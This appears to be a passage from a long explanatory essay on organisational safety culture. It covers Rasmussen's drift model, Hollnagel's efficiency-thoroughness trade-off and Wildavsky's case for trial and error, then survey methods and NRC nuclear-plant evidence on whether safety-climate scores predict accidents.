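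Safety clutter grows because adding an activity is easier than removing one. *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, an article from the safety-software company myosh, describes organisations where nobody demanded evidence before adding an activity. Even deliberate attempts to simplify were likely to produce more general rules and so more clutter. Blame probably contributes, because people will ask who removed a check if an accident follows, but few will ask who added checks that made no difference.

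Seeming useless is not enough reason for managers to cut an activity. It is clutter only if it contributes nothing, which is very hard to establish when its purpose is to prevent a rare disaster. The software firm's review would look like clutter in about eight decades out of ten. WorkSafe Queensland's *Safety clutter and what to do about it* more modestly recommends doubting whether safety work does what its designers intended and going to see how people use it, which applies the nuclear industry's questioning attitude to the safety department itself.

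### Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary

Written rules control daily work less than the people who write them suppose. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, thought that nobody follows rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by following every rule exactly. It also means that after an accident, investigators can easily find someone who broke a rule. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) seeks to explain why whole organisations come to work in dangerous ways when no one has decided that they should.

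Rasmussen pictured everyday work as a point moving in a space with three boundaries. Beyond one, the company goes out of business, beyond another, staff have more work than they can bear, and the third is the boundary of safe operation. Managers push for efficiency, which moves the point away from bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures push it towards the safety boundary. People also constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of molecules in a gas, and they tend to keep the variations that save money or effort.

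Little discourages shortcuts, especially in a well-protected system. If a plant has several defences against an accident, skipping one usually has no visible effect, so the shortcut becomes the normal way to work. How much danger it adds depends on whether other people, perhaps in another department or company, have weakened the other defences.

Rasmussen's main example was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, lorries weighed more than stated, and there were too many passengers. Managers had moved the ship to a route with a different type of berth, and the crew were short of time. The people responsible for each problem were trying to save time or money in their own area, and none of them could see how the effects combined. In Rasmussen's view, if the last mistake before such an accident had been prevented,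 another would probably have set it off later.

Rasmussen considered several ways to keep work from crossing the boundary of safe operation. Engineers can move normal work further from the boundary, but people tend to use up the extra room, as he thought drivers did with anti-lock brakes. Managers can campaign for a better safety culture to counter the pressure to save money and effort, but a campaign works only while it continues. Rasmussen preferred to find the boundary, make it visible to the people doing the work and let them practise recovering when they get close. He thought that working near a known boundary might be safer than keeping a very wide margin, because pressure would wear the margin away in ways nobody could predict.

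On this account, keeping well away from danger does not guarantee safety, and may leave people unaware of where the danger begins. But Rasmussen's preferred remedy works only if someone can find that boundary, and with a new technology the only way to find it may be to cross it.

The evidence for drift comes mainly from past accidents. Besides Zeebrugge, Rasmussen cited Flixborough, Bhopal and Chernobyl, and said that competitive pressure to cut costs had moved all the organisations involved towards disaster. Chernobyl fits this poorly, since a Soviet power station had no competitors, although production targets could have had a similar effect. He did not compare these cases with companies that faced the same pressure and stayed safe. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation. This supports the logic of the model, but a simulation based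 on Rasmussen's assumptions cannot establish how often real companies drift.

### Hollnagel's trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness

Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, described the same pressure within a single task. People nearly always have to divide limited time between preparing to do something and doing it, which Hollnagel (2013), in *The ETTO Principle*, called the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. An activity needs some of each to succeed, because people who prepare for too long may not finish and those who prepare too little may do the wrong thing.

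Workers usually decide whether to check something by rules of thumb, such as "it looks fine" or "it's normally OK, no need to check". Two others on Hollnagel's list are dangerous together, because one person can skip a check expecting a colleague to do it later, while the colleague skips it assuming someone has already done it.

He gave an old example of a circular-saw operator who pushed boards past the blade with his fingers instead of the stick provided. The man had done this about 20 times a day for three months, more than 1,500 times in all, before he lost his thumb. His experience had led him to believe the shortcut was safe. At 20 cuts a day, even a risk of 1 in 1,500 means an accident about every 75 working days.

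Other shortcuts keep a system running. At Frankfurt airport, a controller's standard instruction to an arriving aircraft took about 4.7 seconds to say, and a shortened version took 3.0. With 50 arrivals an hour and 14 transmissions for each, saving one second per transmission frees more than 11 minutes an hour. Banning all informal phrases would make each message more precise but leave controllers less time to watch the traffic.

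Safety clutter makes this trade-off harder, because every new form takes time from the work itself. Hollnagel cited research which found that emergency surgery for a broken hip involved about 75 clinical guidelines and policies. A surgical team that stopped to consult all of them would delay the operation far too long.

Hollnagel concluded that making such a trade-off is never wrong in itself, and that people get blamed for being efficient only when hindsight shows that they should have been thorough. He was right about hindsight, but some trade-offs are bad even on the information people have at the time. Reason's technician had the proper equipment available, but walked under the aircraft with a torch to save effort. The software firm's calculation gives a rough way to identify bad trade-offs, since a check deserves more time when a mistake could have worse consequences.

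### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that modern societies demanded too much caution. He made the case in a letter dated 1 April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) describes his opponents as wanting to forbid new activities without guarantees against error. He replied that nobody can know how something new will turn out, so such a rule would forbid everything new and would have blocked the steam engine.

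His argument was about safety as well as progress. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and people improve them by finding out what goes wrong. If a society allows fewer trials, it makes fewer mistakes, but it also learns less and leaves more faults uncorrected. It also keeps the dangers that the new machine might have removed.

Wildavsky expanded this argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988), where he contrasted two strategies. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers. Resilience means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. He thought resilience usually works better, because people can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur and cannot tell in advance which ones are real. Money they spend on imaginary dangers is not available when a real one arrives.

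He also argued that richer societies are safer, since they have more to spare in an emergency. In an example quoted in the essay *Carrying the Fire*, he compared the Los Angeles earthquake of 1971, which killed few people, with a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year, which killed far more. But Los Angeles also had building codes for earthquakes, which are a form of anticipation.

Short accepted much of Wildavsky's argument but objected to some of the inferences. Wildavsky had reasoned that because society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep appearing, the sources of those hazards must do more good than harm. Short answered that many of these "new" hazards were newly discovered by scientists, not newly introduced by industry, and that public health had improved partly because governments watched for trouble. Katzman (1988), in a review also titled *Searching for Safety*, was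 more sympathetic but doubted that extra wealth always brings extra safety, noting that people in Utah lived much longer than people in Nevada, although Nevada was richer.

### When errors are neither small nor survivable

Wildavsky accepted that trial and error has limits. As Short quoted him, "one must sample the unknown in small doses". He accepted that backups are useful only if they do not all fail together. He also preferred anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it.

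These conditions leave out the hardest case, a danger that is both unpredictable and too large to recover from. Wildavsky's general rule is that people should rely on resilience when they cannot predict dangers, but resilience cannot help a society that does not survive the error. He and Weiner had come close to this problem ten years earlier in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978). They wrote that people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from if the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. They added that the number of possible nightmares has no limit, so a society could exhaust itself preparing for disasters that never come.

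Morone and Woodhouse thought trial and error unpromising because an error may spread very widely, be irreversible or take years to show. Polluted groundwater can take centuries to recover, for example, and scientists needed about 25 years to establish the harmful effects of the pesticide DDT. Much the same reasons make Facebook's method unsuitable for a reactor. The disagreement over OpenAI's iterative deployment is partly about whether its releases could cause errors of this kind.

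The history of chemicals supports Wildavsky more than Morone and Woodhouse had expected. They had assumed that trial and error would fail with toxic substances because the effects are slow and severe. In fact, pesticide regulators had many ways of learning about the effects and repeatedly corrected their policies. But as chemicals multiplied and more people were exposed to them, waiting for harm became less acceptable, and regulators began to screen new chemicals before companies could sell them.

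Regulators of genetic research in the 1970s used both strategies. Scientists had learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some people feared that this would create new epidemic diseases. The US National Institutes of Health at first prohibited six classes of experiment. For the rest, it required physical barriers and organisms unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, so an error would probably stay small. As experience grew without any known harm to health, the agency allowed more experiments under lighter containment, and eventually dropped all the prohibitions and most of the containment requirements.

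This was trial and error, but the regulators allowed trials only after making sure that errors would be survivable. A firm that releases first and adds protections later reverses this order. The method also depends on the hazard. Morone and Woodhouse thought that genetic research became freer, while nuclear regulation became stricter, because scientists could contain and test the risks of gene splicing more easily than those of reactors. They also attributed the good American safety record partly to luck and to harm that had not yet appeared.

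An error that a society survives may still kill the people closest to it. Short criticised Wildavsky for totalling benefits and harms across society while paying little attention to who receives them. People living beside a chemical plant may reasonably refuse to accept a harm that is small only for society as a whole. Katzman, who was sympathetic to the book, said that the least acceptable technologies are those that benefit many people and concentrate the harm on a few. He saw spreading the cost of accidents as a form of resilience, so he was surprised that Wildavsky attacked American liability law, which lets victims sue for compensation.

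## How is safety culture measured?

Serious accidents are too rare for an accident record to be a good measure of safety culture. To detect problems earlier, people need leading indicators, which are measures meant to change before accidents happen. They can survey employees, rate the organisation on a maturity scale, have outsiders assess it, or examine records of what staff actually do.

### Asking employees

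Surveys of safety climate go back to Dov Zohar's 1980 study of Israeli factories. Managers tended to blame workers for poor safety, but Zohar turned attention to what workers could see of their managers. According to *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety* (Lestari, Sunindijo and colleagues, 2020), he defined climate as a summary of the "molar perceptions" (overall perceptions) that employees share about their workplace.

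Most current questionnaires ask people how far they agree with a list of statements. NOSACQ-50, a 50-item Nordic questionnaire, covers topics such as whether managers want employees to follow safety rules even when the schedule is tight. Hospital surveys ask staff whether they feel others hold their mistakes against them. The IAEA's *Safety Culture Perception Survey*, a sample survey for nuclear plants, includes the statements "Production never takes priority over safety in my team" and "It is easy to report a safety incident". Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, commissioned academics in Manchester to write a questionnaire for the British nuclear industry, and they describe it in *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory*.

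Climate is shared among employees, so a researcher cannot simply average their answers and call the result the team's climate. Suppose two maintenance teams of five people rate the statement "I feel comfortable intervening to stop unsafe situations" from 1 to 5. The first team answers 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3, and the second answers 5, 5, 5, 2 and 3. Both average 4, but one person on the second team is uncomfortable intervening and another is unsure, and they may be the two who work at night.

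Researchers check for agreement with an index called r_wg, which compares the spread of a group's answers with the spread that random answers would produce:

r_wg = 1 − (variance of the group's answers ÷ variance of random answers).

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If people pick among the five answers at random, the mean is 3 and the squared distances are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, so the variance is 2. For the teams' answers, statisticians divide the total by one less than the number of people to correct for the small sample. The first team's squared distances add up to 2, so its variance is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 and its index is 0.75. The second team's squared distances add up to 8, so its variance is 2 and its index is 0. Its members agree no better than people answering at random, so their average of 4 does not describe a shared view.

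A team can have high agreement and a poor safety climate. If its members answered 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, the index would be 0.9, because they agree that stopping unsafe work is uncomfortable. The index can also overstate agreement, because many people avoid low marks in any survey. If members didn't agree and simply chose at random among 3, 4 and 5, the variance and the index would both be about 0.67.

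Departments can differ as much as individuals. The IAEA's example uses invented results for a plant called F.A.K.E. On a scale from 1 to 7, the services staff rate their leaders' support for safety at 3.68, while the nuclear engineers rate it at 5.54. Only 29 per cent of the services staff responded, compared with 92 per cent of the administrators. An average for the whole plant would therefore give too little weight to the services staff, who have the most complaints.

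Comparisons between countries are harder still. Lestari and colleagues surveyed 311 construction workers, supervisors and managers on three large Indonesian sites, using 58 statements and a six-point scale. The average score was 4.45, close to an earlier Australian figure of 4.50, although Australia's construction industry has a much better safety record and stricter enforcement. The researchers suggested that Indonesia's accidents might happen mostly on smaller contractors' sites, which they had not visited. Workers used to dangerous sites may also rate an ordinary one generously, and the researchers found that people accepted poor safety as normal.

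The answers to individual statements were more useful than the total score. Workers on these sites thought their managers treated safety as a top priority and corrected problems quickly, but also that the managers showed no concern when people ignored safety procedures. A site manager could act on that contradiction, but couldn't tell what to change from a score of 4.45.

### Can a questionnaire reach the culture itself?

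Frank Guldenmund, a Dutch safety researcher, has argued that questionnaires measure only the surface of a culture. Answers show what people are able and willing to say, which is closer to what Schein calls espoused values than to basic assumptions. At the plant where almost everyone assumes that carelessness causes accidents, staff might still sincerely agree on a questionnaire that errors are opportunities to learn, and the plant would score well.

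Lestari and colleagues had the same difficulty identifying informal rules on building sites, because people may not realise the rules exist. They recommended ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time among the people being studied, as the Berkeley group did on aircraft carriers.

The engineers Apostolakis and Wu, cited in Alexander's *Safety Culture in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2004), raised a related objection. They questioned whether a plant's safety culture can be separated from its culture of normal operation and power production, since the same work processes produce both. A questionnaire limited to safety could miss the promotion or scheduling decisions from which staff learn what their managers really value.

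People who use these surveys can accept most of Guldenmund's objection and still argue that climate is worth measuring. A survey reaches the whole workforce in a few weeks, and managers can repeat it to see which departments have changed. If the share of mechanics who are afraid to report mistakes rises from 5 to 25 per cent, their manager has good reason to act without first uncovering their basic assumptions. Lestari and colleagues add that surveys can improve the climate by involving employees. Guldenmund's objection is therefore mainly a reason not to call the score a measure of culture. Researchers have also tested directly whether climate scores predict accidents.

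### Maturity ladders

Westrum's types of organisation became the basis of another method. The psychologist Patrick Hudson and colleagues, who worked with oil companies, arranged them as a ladder, added steps in between and replaced "bureaucratic" with "calculative". Each level comes with descriptions of typical behaviour, and people choose the one that sounds most like their workplace. The technician who opened the wrong valve and closed it in time might get these responses to her report:

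| Level | What happens after the report |
|---|---|
| Pathological | Her manager blames her and tells nobody |
| Reactive | Managers do nothing until a wrong valve causes damage, then act quickly |
| Calculative | An official records the slip, and it appears in the quarterly statistics |
| Proactive | Her manager has someone look for other confusing labels before the next slip |
| Generative | Staff at every level already look for such traps, and she warns the plant next door herself |

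A ladder gives people shared terms and an idea of what to try next. It is most useful for starting a discussion. If a plant's managers rate its culture "proactive" and the night shift rates it "reactive", the disagreement is more informative than either rating.

The ladder is a crude measurement. People rate their own organisation, and managers have an obvious reason to rate it highly. The steps are not evenly spaced, so an average level of 3.4 means very little. Using a ladder also means assuming that organisations improve in one order, but a company could have excellent maintenance planning, which belongs near the top, and still punish people who admit mistakes.

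### Assessment by outsiders

An outside team can compare what people say with what they do by reading documents, watching people at work and interviewing them. The team can also ask follow-up questions when something doesn't fit. For example, if staff say that nobody gets blamed for errors, an inspector can ask what happened to the last person who made one.

According to Alexander, the IAEA's 1991 INSAG report listed 143 questions for examining a safety culture but did not explain what to conclude from the answers. The agency later expanded the questions in its guidelines for visiting teams. It told the teams to examine the plant's headquarters and regulator as well as the plant, and to avoid "any suggestions of grading, rating, or comparison". Operators probably find it easier to be frank with a team that will not grade them, but one critic pointed out that a plant with a poor culture might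 receive an overwhelming list of corrections and not know where to begin.

Starting in 2016, the IAEA merged the overlapping lists of traits from several nuclear bodies into a single model, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*. The agency's teams use the model as additional criteria for assessing plants in its Independent Safety Culture Assessment, but the agency insists that it is not a checklist.

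The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is more hesitant to intervene. It normally leaves plant owners to assess their own culture and steps in when it sees signs of trouble, according to Lochbaum's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017), a critical report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The NRC does have guidance for independent assessments by its own staff, and NRC reviewers have recommended allowing these earlier, at plants in the first category that brings extra inspections.

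A regulator can miss serious problems if it inspects only where it expects them. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking cooling water had corroded through nearly six inches of the reactor vessel's head, leaving only about a quarter of an inch. Managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor. According to Lochbaum, the NRC had considered Davis-Besse the safest plant in its region, if not the country, and had moved inspection effort elsewhere.

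Inspectors can also assess safety culture by visiting a site. NRC staff reviewed documents, observed work and interviewed employees at the Palisades plant in Michigan between July and September 2026, while the owner was preparing to restart the reactor. They concluded in the NRC's *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Follow-up Inspection Report* (2026) that most employees felt free to raise nuclear safety concerns. In two departments, supply chain and quality assurance, they found signs that people hesitated to raise concerns for fear of retaliation. They found no violations. They still expected a safe restart because other people check these departments' work.

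A site-wide average would probably have hidden this. In a plant of 600 people, 30 frightened employees are only 5 per cent of the workforce, but their fear matters more if they work in quality assurance, because their job is to find other people's mistakes.

Outside assessors see a plant for a few weeks, when everyone knows they are there, and another team might judge the same interviews differently. Repeated visits help a little. After a 2021 incident damaged fuel in a research reactor at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NRC ordered a series of assessments by a consultant. NIST's *Third Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment Report* covers the visit of March to May 2025, which was meant to check whether the improvements had lasted.

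### Reports, repairs and stopped work

Ordinary records also provide evidence of staff culture, such as near-miss reports, lists of overdue repairs and notes of when someone stopped a job. Managers can collect these continuously without asking anyone to fill in a questionnaire.

Near-miss reports are the hardest of these to interpret, because their number depends both on how many near misses happen and on what share of them people report. Suppose technicians at a plant open the wrong valve 200 times a year and report one case in ten, so managers hear of 20. The plant then improves its labels and stops punishing people who report. The errors fall to 120 a year, and technicians now report half. Managers hear of 60 cases, three times as many as before, although the plant has become safer. The rise in safety reports at British Airways in the early 1990s may have been an example of this.

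Judging departments by their number of reported incidents penalises honest reporting. Lestari and colleagues make this point about incident rates in general, since organisations that report and investigate diligently look worse than careless ones. A manager can get some idea of what a rise in reports means by looking at how serious the events are and whether staff sign their reports. A rise in signed reports of trivial slips suggests that trust is growing, while a rise in reports of serious failures suggests that danger is.

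People who take their concerns to the regulator have often lost faith in the channels inside their company, so a rise in these reports can be a warning sign. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* lists the number of allegations the NRC received each year from each plant's workers, including former employees, contractors and anonymous sources. Palisades had 1 in 2022, 1 in 2023, 3 in 2024, 8 in 2025 and 12 in the first nine months of 2026. The inspectors concluded that the plant's leaders could have noticed the problem earlier in their own records.

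These are raw counts, however, and a site preparing to restart may produce more allegations because more people work there. The two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia produced 29 allegations in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 2 in the first nine months of 2026. Much of that fall is probably because the construction workers left. To compare sites properly, the agency would need to divide each site's count by the number of people working there.

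Records of overdue repairs can reveal a problem that surveys about speaking up would miss. NRC staff, quoted by Lochbaum, distinguished two ways plants had gone wrong. At Millstone in Connecticut, employees kept quiet because they feared retaliation. Employees at Davis-Besse raised problems, but managers left many of them uncorrected for long periods. The number of reports at Davis-Besse would have looked healthy, but the list of unfinished repairs would have shown the problem. Millstone might have had few reports and few unfinished repairs on its list, and only a confidential interview or survey would have revealed the employees' fear.

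In 2003 and 2004, three outside teams all thought the main problem at the neighbouring Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey was slow and ineffective repairs, which had given many workers the impression that managers didn't care whether safety equipment worked. One team's survey also found that 15 to 20 per cent of workers did not consider the confidential programme for raising concerns a workable way to report a problem.

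The number of times staff stop work is useful mainly alongside other evidence. A year without stoppages could mean that nothing dangerous happened or that nobody dared to stop work. If nine in ten employees say they feel comfortable stopping an unsafe job but none has ever done so, a manager should find out why.

Few studies compare such records with survey answers. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, describes one in which analysts compared a contractor's internal figures with answers to a survey of 39 statements about safety culture. The contractor had hired outside evaluators because of an event on its site, and EFCOG noted that few others would have both kinds of data. Organisations that have had trouble may therefore be overrepresented among those that researchers can study this way.

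### Fear of answering, and gaming the numbers

Employees who are afraid to report a hazard may also be afraid to say so in a survey. Consultants who survey nuclear plants have found that workers rarely admit to wrongdoing, even in a confidential questionnaire, so the consultants often ask about colleagues. In 2003, 8 per cent of workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant said that they had suffered harassment, retaliation or similar treatment for raising concerns, and 15 per cent said that they knew a colleague who had. Workers may be more candid about colleagues than about themselves, but the second figure also counts some cases several times, because hundreds of people can answer yes on the basis of one well-known dismissal.

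Researchers try to reduce the fear by making surveys anonymous and keeping supervisors away, as Lestari and colleagues did. They had to ask their questions in person because many workers had no access to a computer, which may have made some people more guarded. Other surveys protect respondents by not publishing separate results for very small groups. This is sensible, but it means that the answers of a frightened team of eight may be reported only as part of a larger group's average.

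Numbers become less reliable when managers are judged by them. A plant manager who has to shorten the list of overdue repairs can repair more equipment, but extending the deadlines is quicker. The owner of the Salem and Hope Creek nuclear plants guarded against this in 2004 by tracking extended deadlines as well as missed ones. It also began counting maintenance jobs that had to be redone, which makes it harder to shorten the list with hasty repairs.

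A manager whose bonus depends on safety survey scores has a reason to remind staff, shortly before the survey, how much the department has done for safety. Targets for near-miss reports can produce many trivial reports, and targets for fewer incidents encourage people to hide them. An organisation gets more accurate figures if it uses them to decide where to look for problems and keeps them out of decisions about pay.

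### The US nuclear regulator surveys its own staff

The NRC expects plant operators to protect employees who raise concerns, and its inspector general has commissioned surveys of the agency's own staff since 1998. NRC staff can formally disagree by refusing to sign a document they think is wrong, which the agency calls non-concurrence, or by using the Differing Professional Opinions Program to challenge a position the agency has already taken.

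For the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *2015 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2016), consultants put 127 items to about 3,670 employees, and 70 per cent responded. On average, 94 per cent of answers about the agency's mission and objectives were favourable, compared with 47 per cent of those about its two procedures for dissent. Thirty-one per cent of staff agreed that using one of these procedures, the opinions programme, did not harm a career, down five percentage points from 2012. In focus groups held before the survey, many employees said that disagreeing with a manager would most likely damage their prospects.

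The other 69 per cent includes people who did not know what to expect as well as those who expected harm. Lochbaum reports that 18 per cent of staff expected bad consequences for their careers in 2012, when about 36 per cent gave the favourable answer. If both figures come from the same question, nearly half of the staff had no opinion. That is still bad for a safety agency, because an engineer who doesn't know whether dissent is safe may stay silent.

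The choice of comparison also affects how good the scores look. The agency scored above the average for US employers in all 12 categories that the consultants could compare, and significantly above it in nine. But its scores were significantly worse than in 2009 in eight of 16 categories, so quoting only the first comparison would conceal a decline.

The consultants also combined some of the answers into an index of safety and others into an index of engagement, which included pride in working for the agency. The two indexes had a correlation of 0.784, so they shared about 61 per cent of their variation. The consultants concluded that the same attitudes drove both. Contented employees may instead give good marks to everything, in which case the safety index partly measures job satisfaction.

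Lochbaum argued that the NRC's own climate was at least as bad as at plants where it had intervened. In a 2015 survey of federal employees, 13 per cent of NRC staff said they could not disclose a suspected violation without fear of reprisal. In 2003, 7 per cent of Davis-Besse workers had told the agency they could not raise concerns without fear. The questions differed, so the figures do not prove that the NRC's climate was worse, but they make it hard for the agency to dismiss its own result as ordinary complaints.

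His figures on staff who used the procedures are more alarming but less reliable. Of those who refused to sign a document in 2013 and later answered questions about it, 75 per cent thought refusing had hurt their next appraisal, 63 per cent said managers had excluded them from work, and 25 per cent reported verbal abuse. These percentages are consistent with a group of only eight people. Utility Dive later reported on an internal study in which every respondent from 2016 who had used the opinions programme felt excluded from work and passed over for promotion. The agency replied that it strongly believed in an environment where employees can speak up without fear.

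The 2015 survey also asked whether the previous one had led to significant action, and only 37 per cent of staff thought it had. The consultants held workshops for managers in March 2016 to plan improvements. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020) found that scores had fallen in all 12 comparable categories, significantly in nine of them, and the consultants had seen no larger decline in seven surveys. The score for dissent procedures fell less than most, but confidence that managers properly resolve the safety issues staff report had one of the largest falls since 2012 within the safety index.

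The agency was shrinking while its leaders reorganised its work and changed how it used estimates of risk. The number of permanent employees invited to take the survey had dropped from 3,670 to 2,802. In focus groups, some staff feared that fewer inspections and tighter schedules would weaken safety. Leaders thought the changes would make the agency more efficient without lowering its standards, and admitted that they had explained this poorly. Senior and middle managers gave far more favourable answers than other staff in nearly every category. A survey can measure this disagreement, but it can't determine whether fewer inspections would weaken safety.

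In the spring of 2020 the agency also launched a survey of its culture in general. It used the answers, along with its regular climate surveys and focus groups, to draw up an improvement plan. The NRC's *Sustaining Transformational Progress* reports that a short follow-up in 2021 found slightly more "constructive" behaviour, such as encouraging others, and significantly less "defensive" behaviour. One defensive behaviour that had declined was an expectation to look for mistakes. The agency counted this as progress, reasoning that such behaviour can be harmful in excess. But the decline may be a loss in a nuclear regulator, because looking for mistakes is much of the job and a questioning attitude is one of the traits the agency asks of plants. A change that would worry a safety specialist can therefore count as an improvement on a questionnaire written for organisations in general.

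The argument over how fast the NRC should work now extends to how much time it should spend on dissent. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), an advocacy group, wants the agency to hear differing views without spending disproportionate resources on them, and to match its response to the importance of the safety issue. In 2026 the NRC was rewriting many of its regulations under an executive order. That September, in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked the NRC for every refusal to sign and every differing opinion that staff had filed about the changes, along with managers' replies. If staff filed few, the lawmakers will still need to find out whether staff agreed with the changes or kept their objections to themselves.

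## Do the measurements predict accidents?

Employee surveys are only a rough predictor of safety problems. Workplaces that score higher on safety surveys tend to have fewer injuries, and nuclear plants that score higher tend to have fewer emergency shutdowns. These relationships are weak to moderate, and they exist partly because past injuries lower employees' opinion of their employer. Nobody has shown that a survey can predict a disaster, mainly because there are too few disasters to compare.

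### Survey scores and the record of US nuclear plants

For organisations with catastrophic hazards, *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) provides the most relevant evidence. It compared survey answers from almost every US nuclear plant with the plants' records. Morrow and Barnes worked for the NRC, and Koves worked for INPO, the industry body that owned the survey data.

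In the summer of 2010, about 100 randomly chosen people at each site received an invitation to take part, and 48 per cent responded. The researchers kept the answers of 2,876 people at 63 sites, or 97 per cent of the country's operating plants. They began with 110 statements and reduced them to 60, which people rated from 1 to 7. The statements fell into nine groups, which the researchers called factors:

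- management commitment to safety
- willingness to raise concerns
- decision-making
- supervisors' responsibility for safety
- questioning attitude
- communication about safety
- personal responsibility for safety
- the priority of safety over production
- quality of training

The researchers called the result a measure of safety culture, although a survey taken once comes closer to measuring safety climate. They then compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a negative correlation here means sites with better scores tended to have fewer problems. An asterisk means chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time.

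| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Allegations that workers made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings with a cause related to culture | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Such findings about human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Such findings about identifying and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Recurring themes in findings that worried the NRC | −0.23 | −0.26* |
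| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Rate of events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Rate of accidents that injured workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Thirteen of the 22 correlations are marked as statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about one. Some of the measures overlap, so the 13 are not all independent, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

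The correlations are fairly weak. A correlation of −0.27 between a site's score and its shutdowns the next year means that the two shared about 7 per cent of their variation. If both followed a bell curve, a site with an above-average score would have about a 59 per cent chance of having fewer shutdowns than the typical site, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. A regulator could use such a score to help decide which plant to visit first, but not to declare a plant safe.

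The 2011 figures are the fairer test, because some of the 2010 events happened before people answered the survey. Morrow and colleagues thought the relationships were stronger and more consistent in 2010, the year of the survey. That was true when they used all nine factors together, but not for the overall score, whose average correlation was about −0.26 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011.

Together, the nine factors accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in allegations in 2010 and 48 per cent in 2011. Both figures are much higher than 7 per cent, but nine columns of random numbers would account for about 15 per cent of the variation among 63 sites. For most of the other measures in 2011, the nine factors accounted for little or no more than that 15 per cent.

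Sites where people saw less of a questioning attitude tended to have more allegations in both years, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.48. Training quality had the strongest correlation with shutdowns in 2010, at −0.46, but a year later the correlation was only −0.09. The personal responsibility factor was nearly useless for telling good plants from bad ones, because almost everyone agrees with statements like "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". The average score was 6.54 out of 7.

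Several of the performance measures are also not independent of what the survey measures. Allegations come largely from the same workforce, and a person who distrusts managers may both give low survey scores and call the regulator. Inspectors decide which findings have a cause related to culture. Shutdowns and chemical impurities are better tests because they depend less on anyone's opinion of the plant. But even these do not establish that culture was the cause, because a plant that ran badly in 2010 may simply have continued to run badly in 2011, and the researchers did not adjust for this.

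### What the combined studies show

Researchers in other industries have mostly compared surveys with injuries. A meta-analysis combines many such studies, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. Meta-analyses by Sharon Clarke (2006) and Michael Christian and colleagues (2009) both found that a better climate goes with fewer accidents. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) then separated the studies more carefully by whether the injuries came before or after the survey. The table gives its main results, which the researchers adjusted upwards because questionnaires are imperfect measures.

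| Meta-analysis | What it compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke | Climate and earlier accidents, 25 studies | −0.22 |
| Clarke | Climate and later accidents, 6 studies | −0.33 or −0.35 (later papers differ) |
| Christian and colleagues | One person's view of climate and accidents or injuries, 27 samples | −0.14 |
| Christian and colleagues | A group's shared view and its accidents or injuries, 13 samples | −0.39 |
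| Beus and colleagues | Earlier injuries and a group's shared view, 10 samples | −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues | A group's shared view and later injuries, 11 samples | −0.24 |

The nuclear results are about the same size. Surveys are better at comparing groups than individuals, probably for two reasons. A careful person in a dangerous workshop may go years without an injury, so one person's record contains little information. Averaging a group's answers also cancels out some individual moods and grudges. A company can therefore use a survey to find a worrying department, but not to predict which employee will get hurt next.

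Climate correlates more strongly with behaviour, such as following procedures or attending safety meetings. Morrow and colleagues reported correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 from the same group of meta-analyses. However, the people who rated the climate usually also reported on the behaviour, and someone who wants to please an employer may give flattering answers about both.

A wider meta-analysis suggests that safety surveys also partly measure whether an organisation is a good place to work. In *Safety at Work*, Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011) combined 203 samples totalling 186,440 people. They found that demands such as hazards and complicated work were associated with burnout, while knowledge, autonomy and support were associated with engagement. The most important demands differed by industry, but a supportive environment explained the most variation in every industry. This fits the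 NRC's survey of its own staff, in which safety and engagement scores rose and fell together.

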